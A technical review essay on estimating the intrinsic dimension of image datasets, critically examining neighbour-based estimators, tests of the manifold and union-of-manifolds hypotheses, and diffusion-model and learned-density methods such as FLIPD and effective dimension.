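The best-known limit on sample size comes from the study of chaotic systems. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, considered an older method, which counts the pairs of points closer than a distance r and infers the dimension from how fast the count grows with r. N points form about N²/2 pairs. If the count grows like rᵈ up to the full width R of the dataset, about (N²/2)(r/R)ᵈ pairs are closer than r. At least one such pair must exist at the smallest r in use. Ignoring the factor of 2, this means that

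$$d \le \frac{2\ln N}{\ln(R/r)} .$$

The growth can be followed over a tenfold range of distances only if the dimension d is at most 2 log₁₀ N, where N is the number of images. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, this limit is about 12. *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations* (Hong and Hong, 1994) proposed a stricter condition, N > √2 (√27.5)ᵈ, which lowers the limit to 8. The estimates for ImageNet are well above both limits.

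These limits don't rule out an estimate of 43, because the maximum-likelihood estimator doesn't need a tenfold range of distances. In 43 dimensions, an image's 20th neighbour is typically less than 10 per cent further away than its first. But the shortage of data makes the estimate hard to interpret. If 1.2 million images evenly filled a 43-dimensional ball, the nearest neighbour of the image at the centre would be about 72 per cent of the way to the edge, compared with about 25 per cent in ten dimensions. The estimator's derivation assumes that the manifold is nearly flat and evenly populated out to the kth neighbour, which is implausible when that neighbourhood reaches most of the way to the edge of the dataset.

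Estimates are usually too low when the true dimension is high. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) explain in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* that when neighbourhoods take up much of the space that the data occupy, the ratios between neighbour distances become too large, which lowers the estimate. Levina and Bickel had observed this problem in their simulations and said that all dimension estimators share it. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* showed that the underestimation by both maximum likelihood and TwoNN grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

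Pope and colleagues saw the same effect in photographs. They added random noise with a known number of dimensions to CIFAR-10, so the true dimension was at least that number. At k = 5, the estimate was 27.6 for 256 dimensions of noise and 196.6 for 2,560, 9 to 13 times too low. They suggest that the sample was too small and that the original variation between photographs may still have dominated the distances. Estimates for ordinary photographs could miss fine detail in the same way. Diffusion models, which don't rely on distances between training images, give much higher estimates.

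### Edges, pixel distance and noise

Other errors make estimates too high. Levina and Bickel estimated a dimension of 3.1 for a video of a hand rotating along a one-dimensional path. They considered this reasonable because several basis images are needed to represent the different poses. However, the number of basis images needed is the dimension of the flat space containing the path. The path itself is a curve, which has one dimension however much it bends.

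Sharp edges may explain part of the excess. When the black disc slides across a white page, the distance between images grows as the square root of how far the disc moves. The disc can therefore move a distance proportional to r² before the image changes by r, so the number of neighbours within r also grows as r². The estimator returns 2, although the disc moves only along a line. In real images, blur limits this effect to movements larger than about a pixel, but with few frames, even the nearest neighbours may be that far apart. Because the estimates can be too high, it is unsafe to treat them as lower bounds, as many researchers do.

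Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how similar two images are. If a picture has black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel changes every value by the maximum amount. Replacing a 10 by 10 patch of sky with a bird changes at most 300 of the 150,528 values, so it moves the picture at most 1/22 as far in pixel space. An image's nearest neighbours may share its background and brightness but show something else, and a dimension estimated from them may have little to do with the objects.

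Noise affects the smallest distances most, which would explain why the estimates for Rueff and colleagues' films of scale models rose so steeply as the light faded. The estimates did not change under a simulated full moon, but reached about 7 and 20 at the next two light levels. At the darkest level they overlapped the range for ImageNet, although a few controlled movements produced all the variation apart from noise. When Rueff and colleagues measured distances between the internal features of a ResNet-18 instead of between pixels, the estimate in the dark was about 25, which suggests that the network filtered out some of the noise.

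The daylight estimates of 2 to 3 were low at least partly because consecutive frames are so similar. Measured by the network's features, frames from different sequences were typically 2.44 times as far apart as frames from the same sequence. If pixel distances follow the same pattern, a frame's nearest neighbours are mostly other frames from its own sequence. The estimate then mainly measures how the machinery moved the scene, and is barely affected by the variety between scenes.

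Collecting more images would reduce the underestimate that comes from sparse data, but it would also bring neighbours closer together, so noise would make up more of the distance between them. Facco and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate on random subsets of different sizes and looking for a range in which it stays constant. For 1,032 handwritten 2s, they found a steady value of 13.4 with subsets of 300 to 500 images, and concluded that noise made the estimate from the full set too high. Nobody knows whether large photographs have such a range, since sparse data and noise could affect the estimate at every sample size.

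### Comparisons and calibration

Researchers often accept that estimates are too low but still use them to compare datasets, assuming that all are off to a similar extent. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) undermines that assumption. Most layers of an image classifier are Lipschitz maps, meaning they can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. Such layers cannot increase the true dimension of the data. Yet TwoNN estimates rise over the early layers of many networks. In a ResNet-34, they rise even for images of a single class.

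At least some of these estimates must therefore be wrong, and by different amounts at different layers. If the higher estimates in the middle of a network were correct, the images entering it would have to have a dimension at least that high. The proof concerns layers of a network, so it does not refute the ranking of datasets by Pope and colleagues. But it shows that the higher of two estimates need not correspond to the higher dimension, even when both come from the same estimator.

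Calibrating the estimator on simulated data can reduce the bias. DANCo, an established method, simulates datasets the same size as the real one by drawing points from balls of 1, 2, 3 and more dimensions. It then selects the dimension whose simulated points best match the real data in both the distances to neighbours and the angles between them. Angles are informative because random directions become closer to perpendicular as the dimension grows. The simulated points are as sparse as the real ones, so much of the error is common to both and cancels when they are compared.

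Huang and colleagues kept the two kinds of evidence separate to find out which one causes an error. With noise equal to 40 per cent of the typical distance between neighbours, DANCo's average error on 24 test manifolds was 27.7 per cent. The error fell to 17.6 per cent when they replaced the distance to the nearest neighbour with ratios of the distances to farther neighbours.

In another test, they simulated 70-dimensional data whose points differed widely in overall size, as photographs differ in contrast. DANCo's estimate was only 22.8. It rose to 66.7 when they stopped requiring the average angle to match the simulation, and to 71.9 when they kept that requirement but removed the differences in size. When they reduced similar differences in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the angles moved closer to the simulated ones, which suggests that contrast also distorts estimates for photographs.

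But calibration is only as good as the resemblance between the simulated points and the data. Levina and Bickel objected to it in 2004 because the bias depends on how the points are distributed. Good results on test manifolds don't remove this objection. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) compared many estimators on standard test manifolds in spaces of 3 to 96 dimensions and found that the best settings for one manifold often did not suit another. The pixel space of ImageNet photographs has far more dimensions, and nobody knows which simulated shape to compare the photographs with.

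## Testing whether images form one smooth manifold

A set of images can have a low dimension without being a manifold. For example, a figure eight is one-dimensional, but four branches meet at its crossing, which doesn't look like a straight line however far you zoom in. A dimension estimator returns about 1 at nearly every point, so it doesn't reveal the crossing. Researchers have to test the shape of the data to find crossings, gaps and changes of dimension.

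### Patches of nine pixels

The clearest result about shape comes from Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003), who cut random 3 by 3 pixel patches from several thousand greyscale photographs of natural scenes and took the logarithm of each pixel's brightness. They kept the fifth of the patches with the highest contrast, which they calculated from the differences between neighbouring pixels. They then subtracted each patch's average and divided by its contrast. These two steps remove two of the nine degrees of freedom, so the patches lie on a seven-dimensional sphere.

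Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008) examined where on this sphere the patches are densest. They used persistent homology, which joins points closer than a threshold and records which holes last as the threshold rises. With a coarse measure of density, the densest patches formed a circle of gradients from dark to light, one for each direction. A finer measure revealed two more circles, and all three fit on a surface called a Klein bottle.

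Two angles specify a point on this surface. The first, θ, is the direction in which the brightness changes. The second, φ, sets the profile of that change. If w = u cos θ + v sin θ is the position of a pixel (u, v) along the chosen direction, its brightness, before the patch is centred and rescaled, is

$$w\cos\varphi + w^2\sin\varphi .$$

At φ = 0 the patch brightens steadily from one side to the other, like an edge. At φ = 90° it has a dark line between two bright sides, and at φ = 270° it has a bright line between two dark sides. Turning θ by 180° reverses the edge but leaves both lines unchanged. The circle of patches given by φ is therefore reflected after a half turn of θ, which makes the surface a Klein bottle rather than a torus.

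*Atlas-based Manifold Representations for Interpretable Riemannian Machine Learning* (Robinett, Madejski and colleagues, 2025) uses this surface to test software that learns manifolds from data. It also cites the patch research as support for the manifold hypothesis in image data generally. The patch research can't support so broad a claim, because Lee and colleagues discarded four-fifths of the patches for low contrast, and Carlsson and colleagues set aside many of the rest because they lay in sparse regions.

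Even if every patch lay exactly on the Klein bottle, the set of whole images could still have a very high dimension. A grey picture of 222 by 222 pixels divides into 5,476 non-overlapping patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Describing each patch would take two angles, a brightness and a contrast, so the whole picture could need up to 21,904 numbers, compared with 49,284 pixel values. Requiring overlapping patches to lie on the Klein bottle too would lower this limit, but the patch result doesn't determine by how much.

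### One generator or one per class

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) tests whether whole-image data come in separate pieces. The paper starts from a limitation of many generative models, which produce an image by passing a random latent vector through a continuous decoder. If the possible latent vectors form one connected set, the possible images do too.

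Intuitively, the decoder turns a gradual path from the latent vector of a 1 to that of an 8 into an unbroken chain of images, so some of them must lie in any gap between the 1s and the 8s. The formal proof concerns the support of a distribution, which is the smallest closed set that has probability 1. If a closed set C contains the generated images with probability 1, then the latent vectors that the decoder sends into C also form a closed set with probability 1, because the decoder is continuous. These vectors therefore include the whole latent support, so C contains every image the decoder makes from that support. Those images and their limit points form a closed set with probability 1, so they are exactly the support of the generated images. This support is connected if the latent support is, because a continuous function keeps a connected set connected, and so does adding limit points.

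The theorem implies that the probability in the gap can't be exactly zero, but it can be arbitrarily small. A decoder that changes very quickly between a 1 and an 8 would almost never produce an image in between. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the limitation matters in practice.

Brown and colleagues compared a single generator for a whole dataset with a separate generator for each class. They used Wasserstein autoencoders (WAEs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images into latent vectors and decode them again. Training the single generator took the same amount of computing as training all the class generators. If one pass through a dataset takes 1,000 training steps, a class with a tenth of the images takes 100, so ten class generators together also take 1,000.

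The class models have more parameters in total, which could give them an advantage. As a control, Brown and colleagues divided the images among several models by random labels instead of classes. They scored the results by FID, which compares generated and real images through the features of a trained network. Lower scores are better, and each is the mean of three runs:

| Dataset | WAE, single | WAE, random labels | WAE, per class | VAE, single | VAE, random labels | VAE, per class |
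|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 110.7 | 155.4 | 81.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 61.1 | 36.8 | 100.1 | 125.6 | 87.7 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 93.2 | 115.6 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 154.7 | 133.3 | 213.8 | 232.3 | 202.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 146.5 | 209.9 | 198.4 | 220.9 | 203.3 |

The class models did best on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On SVHN, the random-label WAEs had the best mean score, but the standard errors of the other two WAE scores were 12.2 and 15.2, so three runs are too few to rank the WAEs.

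On CIFAR-100, the class models did worse than the single model, and much worse for WAEs. Brown and colleagues suggest that 500 images per class were too few. If the control also used 100 groups, its models had equally few images and still scored 146.5, so too few images would not fully explain the result. They also argue that giving WAEs the class label as an extra input improves them on CIFAR-100, but their table shows the opposite, with 206.0 for these WAEs and 145.0 for ordinary ones. Their results for a two-step model, which first trains a VAE and then learns the distribution of its latent vectors, support their case better. The class version did better than the single version, scoring 189.5 against 204.0.

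Brown and colleagues think gaps between the classes are the simplest explanation for the better scores. But a model trained on one class also has an easier task, because its images are more alike, and random labels don't control for this. If photographs of a rotating chair were divided into front and back views, two models, one for each view, might well score better than a single model, even though the full set is a closed loop with no gap. A better control would divide a connected set of images into neighbouring regions and check whether the split improves the scores.

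Gaps in the data alone would not refute the manifold hypothesis because, as Brown and colleagues note, several separate manifolds of the same dimension count as one manifold. The union of manifolds hypothesis differs from the usual one only if the pieces have different dimensions.

### The dimension of each class

To test this, Brown and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not in SVHN. They then repeated the estimates on 11 random subsamples of each class, using 1,000 images per subsample (300 for CIFAR-100). Except on SVHN, the estimates varied much less between subsamples than between classes, so chance does not explain the differences.

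Bias might still explain some of the differences between classes' estimates. Contrast, noise and uneven density all distort these estimates, and classes of photographs differ in all three. Subsampling a class does not remove these distortions.

A single estimate of dimension can hide differences between parts of a dataset. Brown and colleagues used BigGAN to generate 64,000 images of golden retrievers, with an estimated dimension of 22. They generated another 64,000 by varying only one latent number, and the estimate for these was 3, although their true dimension could be at most 1. The estimate for the two sets together was 5, which describes neither set. This combined estimate is so low because the corrected average gives more weight to small estimates.

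If the dimensions of real classes differ substantially, a generator might benefit from a latent vector whose length matches each class's dimension. It did in the golden retriever experiment, but on real images Brown and colleagues found no consistent benefit over using the same length for every class. With matched lengths, the FID improved from 76.9 to 74.5 on MNIST but worsened from 87.7 to 92.4 on SVHN. Their explanation is that differences of a few dimensions hardly matter in a pixel space with hundreds or thousands.

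On CIFAR-100, three networks tended to be less accurate on classes with higher estimated dimension. The correlations were only −0.24 to −0.27, so estimated dimension accounted for about 6 to 8 per cent of the variance in accuracy between classes.

### Singular points

Brown and colleagues assume that the pieces never touch and that each has a constant dimension. Von Rohrscheidt and Rieck (2022), in *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales*, drop both assumptions and look for singular points, which have no neighbourhood resembling flat space. Their standard example is a pinched torus, whose tube narrows to a point at one place. A thin ring of surface around an ordinary point forms one loop, but around the pinch it forms two separate loops, one on each side.

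Their method checks each data point for this kind of difference. It takes the neighbours between an inner and an outer radius around the point, and uses persistent homology to find the holes in that shell. It then draws the same number of random points from a shell in flat space and compares the holes in the two shells. The average difference over many pairs of radii is the point's Euclidicity score. On a smooth manifold, this score approaches zero as the radii shrink and the sample grows. A high score suggests a singular point nearby.

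The method found the pinch in the torus and the point where two spheres touch. For the spheres, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck used 20,000 points in two dimensions and ten times as many for each extra dimension, to keep the density similar. At that rate, a ten-dimensional test would need about 2 × 10¹² points.

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck assumed a dimension of 10 and used 10,000 images from each, with 50 neighbours per image. Ten perpendicular axes divide the space around an image into 1,024 regions, so 50 neighbours leave most of them empty. The scores ranged from 1.1 to 5.3 on MNIST and from 1.3 to 5.6 on Fashion-MNIST. Images of the digit 1 and of trousers had the lowest scores, and more intricate shapes had the highest. Images of the digit 5 had both low and high scores, which von Rohrscheidt and Rieck take as a hint that images of one class may lie on different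 manifolds.

Nobody knows where the singular points of MNIST are, if it has any, so these scores can't be checked. The scores also correlated at 0.5 to 0.7 with the output of an ordinary outlier detector, so a high score may partly indicate that an image has few close neighbours. Images that a small network misclassified had higher scores on average (0.39 against 0.33 on MNIST, as a share of the maximum), but unusual images would be harder to classify even if there were no singular points.

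### Pieces of different dimension that touch

Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that the dimension of image data changes even within a connected piece. A CW complex is a shape built from cells of various dimensions, with lower-dimensional cells along the boundaries of higher-dimensional ones, such as a solid cube with its faces, edges and corners. Portraits could have this structure. Bearded faces vary in more ways than clean-shaven ones, but a beard can shrink gradually to nothing, so no gap separates the two groups.

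Objects that hide each other have a similar effect. Wang and Wang made 50,000 small images of a rectangle and a disc, using one number to control each shape. The set of images is locally two-dimensional where both shapes are visible, but one-dimensional where the disc covers the rectangle or one shape is outside the frame, because only one number then affects the picture. The estimated local dimension was below 1.5 for 27 per cent of the images.

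To test natural images, Wang and Wang measured how much the estimate varies from one image to the next. Let m(x) be the inverse of the maximum-likelihood estimate at image x, and define

$$I_k = \frac{(k-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\big(\mathbb{E}[m]\big)^2}.$$

Suppose the images lie on a manifold of dimension d that is nearly flat and evenly populated around each image. Then ln(T_{j+1}/T_j), the log ratio of the distances to two successive neighbours, has mean 1/(jd) and variance 1/(jd)². These logarithms are independent, and m(x) is the sum of k − 1 of them with weights j/(k − 1). The weights cancel the j in each term, so m(x) has mean 1/d and variance 1/((k − 1)d²). I_k is therefore about 1 for any d.

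For the rectangle and disc, I_k was 3.55 at k = 20 and 17.25 at k = 100. It was above 1 for every class tested in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Random points on ellipsoids, with the same number of points and about the same ambient dimension, gave values of about 1. Wang and Wang conclude that neither the manifold hypothesis nor the union of manifolds hypothesis fits these classes.

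However, I_k can exceed 1 without a change of dimension. Wang and Wang also made images of two digits that slide independently and never overlap or leave the frame. These images form a set that is two-dimensional throughout, yet I_k rose from 1.04 at k = 10 to 1.26 at k = 50. When a rectangle hid part of one digit, but never all of it, I_k reached 5.26 at k = 50. Both digits' positions still affected the image, though one sometimes had less effect. Wang and Wang count such near-drops in dimension as part of their proposal, but a smooth manifold can have them too.

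Large neighbourhoods make the problem worse. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so 100 neighbours are a fifth of the class, and the density is unlikely to be even across so many images. Points spread smoothly over an ellipsoid don't reproduce that unevenness. The high values are good evidence that the data are not evenly spread over a gently curved manifold, but only weak evidence that their dimension jumps.

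### Effects on the tangent space

Splitting a saliency map into tangent and normal parts requires a tangent space at the image. Of the ways images can fail to form one smooth manifold, gaps between pieces interfere with this the least. If the 1s and the 8s form separate manifolds, each image still has a tangent space, but estimates of it from nearby images must exclude those from the other piece. A single decoder trained on both digits also produces images in the gap, where its tangent directions describe changes to pictures that are not digits.

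If the pieces differ in dimension, the number of tangent directions must differ too. Suppose an image lies on a three-dimensional piece, but a researcher assigns it ten tangent directions because that suits the rest of the dataset. At least seven of the ten lead off the manifold, and any part of the gradient along them wrongly counts as tangent. The fraction of a random vector expected to lie in tangent space also rises, from about 0.05 to 0.10 in a space of 1,024 dimensions. If the researcher assigns too few directions, some natural changes to the image wrongly count as normal to the manifold.

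Where two sheets cross, an image has two tangent spaces, and a direction along one sheet may lead off the other. The space spanned by both tangent spaces also includes diagonal directions that leave both sheets. At the pinch of the torus, the possible directions form a double cone rather than a flat space. Few images would lie exactly on a crossing or a pinch, but estimating an image's tangent space from its neighbours can mix the two sides even when the image is some distance away.

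At the boundary of a higher-dimensional cell, some changes are possible in only one direction. For example, a clean-shaven face can only gain a beard. If the gradient at such a face points towards less beard, following it leads off the set of natural faces, while moving in the opposite direction stays on the set. The fraction of the gradient in tangent space depends only on lengths, so it is the same for both directions. Such images may be common, since many portraits show no beard.

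## Dimension measured with diffusion models and learned image densities

Estimates of the tangent space from neighbouring images are unreliable when the neighbours are far away. Diffusion models let researchers study the space much closer to a single image. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, which it learns to do from photographs with added noise. Researchers can measure how the trained network responds to a slightly noisy copy of any image, even if the dataset contains nothing similar.

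### Why the score points back to the manifold

Take an image x and add independent Gaussian noise with variance t to every pixel value, which gives a noisy image y. Many clean images could have produced y. The guess with the smallest mean squared error is their average, E[x | y], weighted by how probable each one is given y. If p_t is the probability density of noisy images, the score is the gradient of its logarithm, and a standard identity relates it to the best guess:

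$$\nabla \log p_t(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y}{t}.$$

The score is therefore the step from the noisy image to the best guess of the clean image, divided by the noise variance, so a network that removes noise well also provides the score.

If clean images lie on a manifold and the noise is weak, the best guess of the clean image is close to the nearest point on the manifold. The shortest path to a smooth surface meets it at a right angle, so the score points along a normal direction. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for data exactly on a compact smooth manifold, the tangent part of the score becomes negligible compared with the normal part as t shrinks to zero.

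For example, suppose the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane, with a Gaussian spread of variance 1 along it. Noise of variance 0.0001 moves points off the line by about 0.01. The score of a Gaussian is minus each coordinate divided by its variance, so at the point (1, 0.01) it is about (−1, −100). As the noise weakens, the vertical part grows in magnitude, but the horizontal part stays near −1 because it arises only from the data thinning out away from the centre.

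### Counting the normal directions

Stanczuk and colleagues use this to estimate the dimension at one image:

1. Make 4D copies of the image, each with different weak noise.
2. Use the network to calculate the score at each copy.
3. Put these vectors side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of D perpendicular directions.
4. Sort the singular values from largest to smallest and find the biggest drop. The number of values before the drop is the number of normal directions, and D minus this number is the estimate of d.

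In a 100-dimensional space, the method gave a dimension of 11 for a 10-dimensional sphere and 51 for a 50-dimensional one. It gave 1 for a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, while a method based on flat subspaces gave 98. For data from two spheres of dimensions 10 and 30, it gave 10 or 31 depending on the starting point, so it can also describe a union of manifolds.

For handwritten digits, diffusion models give much higher estimates than neighbour-based methods. Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025) quote Stanczuk and colleagues' MNIST estimates as 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9 in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*. Pope and colleagues' neighbour-based estimates for the whole dataset were 7 to 13. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 152 is almost a fifth of the ambient dimension, and it is debatable whether that counts as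 "much smaller".

The neighbour-based estimates are probably too low, for the reasons given earlier, but the diffusion estimates could be too high. If the network has not learned to remove noise in some normal direction, the score along that direction is weak and the method counts it as a tangent direction. Stanczuk and colleagues also found that, for complex data, the biggest drop comes at different places for different images, and they recommend taking the highest estimate. This worked on their test manifolds, but it also selects any overestimates.

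Font-Quer Roset and colleagues applied the diffusion method to 72-by-72-pixel images of radio galaxies. The maximum-likelihood estimator at k = 20 gave about 8 to 38, depending on how unusual the galaxies were, and the diffusion estimates were much larger. But the reported settings don't fit the results. The researchers used 328 noisy copies, and the resulting 328 vectors span at most 328 directions. The method subtracts the number of directions from the number of pixels, 5,184, so as described it can't return a dimension below 4,856. Yet the paper discusses galaxies with estimates under 100.

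### A faster estimator

For one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the singular-value method would need 602,112 evaluations of the network and a matrix with about 9 × 10¹⁰ entries. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) introduced an estimator called FLIPD that needs far fewer evaluations and works with any trained diffusion model.

FLIPD uses the rate at which noise thins out the density. Noise with standard deviation σ spreads the probability on a d-dimensional manifold over a width of about σ in each of the D − d normal directions. The density at a point on the manifold therefore falls in proportion to σ to the power D − d as the noise grows. If p_σ is the density of the noisy images, then

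$$d = D + \lim_{\sigma \to 0} \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(x)}{\partial \ln \sigma}.$$

The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise accumulates, turns this derivative into an expression that contains only the score s. For a model that adds noise without rescaling the image, the estimate at a small σ is

$$\mathrm{FLIPD}(x) = D + \sigma^2\Big(\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x) + \lVert s(x)\rVert^2\Big),$$

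where tr ∇s is the sum of the derivatives of each component of the score with respect to its own pixel value. At the centre of the line in the plane, the score is zero and its two derivatives are about −1 and −10,000. Multiplying their sum by σ² = 0.0001 gives −1.0001, so the estimate is 0.9999, very close to the true dimension of 1.

The original proof covered only flat manifolds, which natural images don't form. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) extended it to smooth curved ones. Tempczyk and others had already shown in 2022 that log p_σ(x) equals (d − D) ln σ plus a term that stays bounded. But a bounded term can oscillate, as a sine wave does, so its derivative need not go to zero. Leung and colleagues prove that it does if the density on the manifold is continuous and positive at x and the data are not too spread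 out.

Their proof also covers unions of manifolds with different dimensions, as long as the manifolds are some minimum distance apart. It therefore doesn't cover manifolds that touch, such as those of bearded and clean-shaven faces in Wang and Wang's proposal.

Leung and colleagues prove a similar result for noise spread evenly over a small ball. With this noise, the formula measures how fast the probability within a distance r of the image grows with r. Neighbour-based estimators use the same growth rate, so both kinds of method estimate the same number. Their results differ because they measure it at different distances and make different errors.

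The theorem assumes that the network has learned the score exactly, which doesn't happen in practice. The FLIPD formula also requires the network's output to be the gradient of some density, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Horvat and Pfister proposed another diffusion-based estimator in 2024, but Leung and colleagues object that it requires training the model differently, so it can't be used on existing models such as Stable Diffusion. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* presents FLIPD's results on images mainly as a measure of the images' complexity, which is a weaker claim than that they give the images' dimension.

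### A check on robot arms

The dimension of robot-arm data can be worked out from the arm's mechanics. An arm with six joints has six degrees of freedom. Requiring its hand to stay on a given plane removes one, so the possible joint positions form a five-dimensional manifold. Rogel Garcia, Kyaw and Kelly (2026) used such data to test the singular-value method in *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics*. They trained a diffusion model for each of two arms, one with six joints and one with seven, on seven such constraints.

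The estimates matched the known dimension in all 13 cases where it was above zero. The maximum-likelihood estimates there were mostly too low, and the gap widened as the dimension rose. In the last case, the constraint left the six-joint arm with only a few isolated positions, so the dimension was zero. The standard rule relies on a drop between two singular values, so it can never classify every direction as normal. Rogel Garcia and colleagues added a zero after the last singular value, and the method then correctly gave a dimension of zero.

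The method also appears to find the right directions, which matters more for saliency maps than finding the right number of them. When Rogel Garcia and colleagues moved generated arm positions along the normal part of the score, the median violation of the constraint fell by a factor of 1.5 to 6.8, and the arm stayed close to where it started. Using the full score reduced the violation about as much, but the arm drifted along the manifold to other solutions.

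The estimates depended strongly on the amount of training data. For the six-joint arm, D was 12 because the model represented each joint angle by its sine and cosine. After training on 500 positions, a smoother version of the estimator gave about 10.8 at new positions but 1.4 at training positions, because the model had memorised the training positions and treated them as nearly isolated points. With 50,000 positions, the two estimates differed by less than 0.3 for every constraint.

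This is good evidence for the singular-value method in spaces of 12 and 14 dimensions. It doesn't test FLIPD, and photographs have thousands of times more dimensions. Rogel Garcia and colleagues got correct results only over a middle range of noise levels. Researchers can check the choice of range against the known mechanics of a robot arm, but they have no comparable check for photographs.

### Dimension at a chosen noise level

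Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, avoid having to choose one noise level by treating dimension as a quantity that depends on it. They define the effective dimension around an image x, at noise variance t, as

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\big\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y]\big\rVert^2 \,\Big|\, x\Big].$$

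The noise adds an average squared error of t in each of the D directions. An ideal denoiser removes this error in directions where images do not vary. Where images vary much more than the noise, the denoiser can't separate the two, and the error remains. Dividing the total remaining error by t therefore counts the directions in which images vary at the scale of the noise. Guth and colleagues show that this equals the FLIPD derivative when the log density is averaged over noisy copies of x and the noise is not taken to zero.

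Suppose the data are Gaussian, with variances λ₁, …, λ_D along D perpendicular directions. The best guess multiplies each noisy coordinate by λ/(λ + t). Its mean squared error is λt/(λ + t), averaged over the data. Dividing by t and adding up the directions gives an average effective dimension of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + t}.$$

With four directions whose variances are 100, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the contributions are:

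| Noise variance t | λ = 100 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.0001 | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 3.00 |
| 0.00001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 3.91 |

These data fill all four dimensions, so they do not lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, but an estimate made only at t = 0.1 would give two dimensions. If the data did lie on a two-dimensional manifold, the estimate would stay at 2 as the noise shrank further. A low estimate at one noise level is therefore weak evidence for a manifold.

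### A learned density for photographs

Guth and colleagues measured effective dimension on ImageNet photographs converted to greyscale and reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, so D = 4,096. Their network outputs a single number, the negative log density of a noisy image. They differentiate this output with respect to the image to get the score, which guarantees that the score is a gradient.

They also train the derivative with respect to the noise variance, because the score gives only the slope of the log density. If two groups of images are far apart, the slopes within each group don't show which is more probable. Strong noise merges the groups, so following the density across noise levels makes it possible to compare their probabilities.

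Guth and colleagues split the dataset in half and trained a separate model on each half to check that the densities did not depend on the particular training images. The two models assigned very different densities to the same picture when each was trained on few images, but nearly identical densities when each was trained on 100,000. This rules out memorisation as the main source of the results, but both models have the same design and could share an error. They fit new images about as well as other recent models, which suggests that any shared error is small.

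Across 50,000 test images, the log density spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, where 10 decibels per dimension means a factor of 10 for every pixel. The highest density was therefore about 10^14,000 times the lowest. Images with high density showed small objects on blank backgrounds, while those with low density were full of fine texture. Textured images still appear in the dataset because there are so many more possible ones.

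Guth and colleagues estimate from the average log density that natural images occupy a fraction of about 10 to the power −1.14D of all possible images, where D is the number of pixels. A set this small need not have a low dimension, because limiting each pixel to 7 per cent of its brightness range would give the same fraction while still letting every pixel vary.

The effective dimension also depended on the image and the noise level. It fell to zero under very strong noise and rose as the noise weakened. Over a wide range of noise levels, some images had a low effective dimension while others had nearly the full 4,096. Images with high density had lower dimensions.

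Part of that range is uninformative. Guth and colleagues scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, so noise variances of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵ correspond to standard deviations of about 25 and 0.8 brightness levels. Below 0.8 levels, rounding in the image files affects the result. At the weakest noise, the effective dimension reaches D for any data, because the model assigns a positive density to every possible image. But images of both kinds also occurred at variances between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵, where neither effect explains the difference between them.

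### What this contradicts

These results contradict the claim that all natural images lie near one manifold whose dimension is much smaller than D, if "near" means within noise of about 1 to 25 brightness levels per pixel. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but the dimension measured around these images varies from image to image.

The variation in dimension between images is compatible with a union of manifolds. However, the usual form of the union hypothesis requires each manifold to be low-dimensional, so it fails for the heavily textured images, where the dimension is nearly 4,096. It could still hold for pictures of small objects on plain backgrounds.

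None of this rules out a low-dimensional manifold at a coarser tolerance, where the effective dimension of every image falls. This effect of tolerance may also explain why Pope and colleagues estimated only 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet, since the distances between photographs are too large to reveal fine texture. Both methods may be roughly right about the same kind of photograph at different scales.

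Shrinking photographs to 64 by 64 pixels probably raises their effective dimension as a share of D, because it removes fine detail that is largely predictable from neighbouring pixels. Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on larger photographs. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the learned densities to noise that is correlated between pixels, but uses them to restore damaged images rather than to measure dimension.

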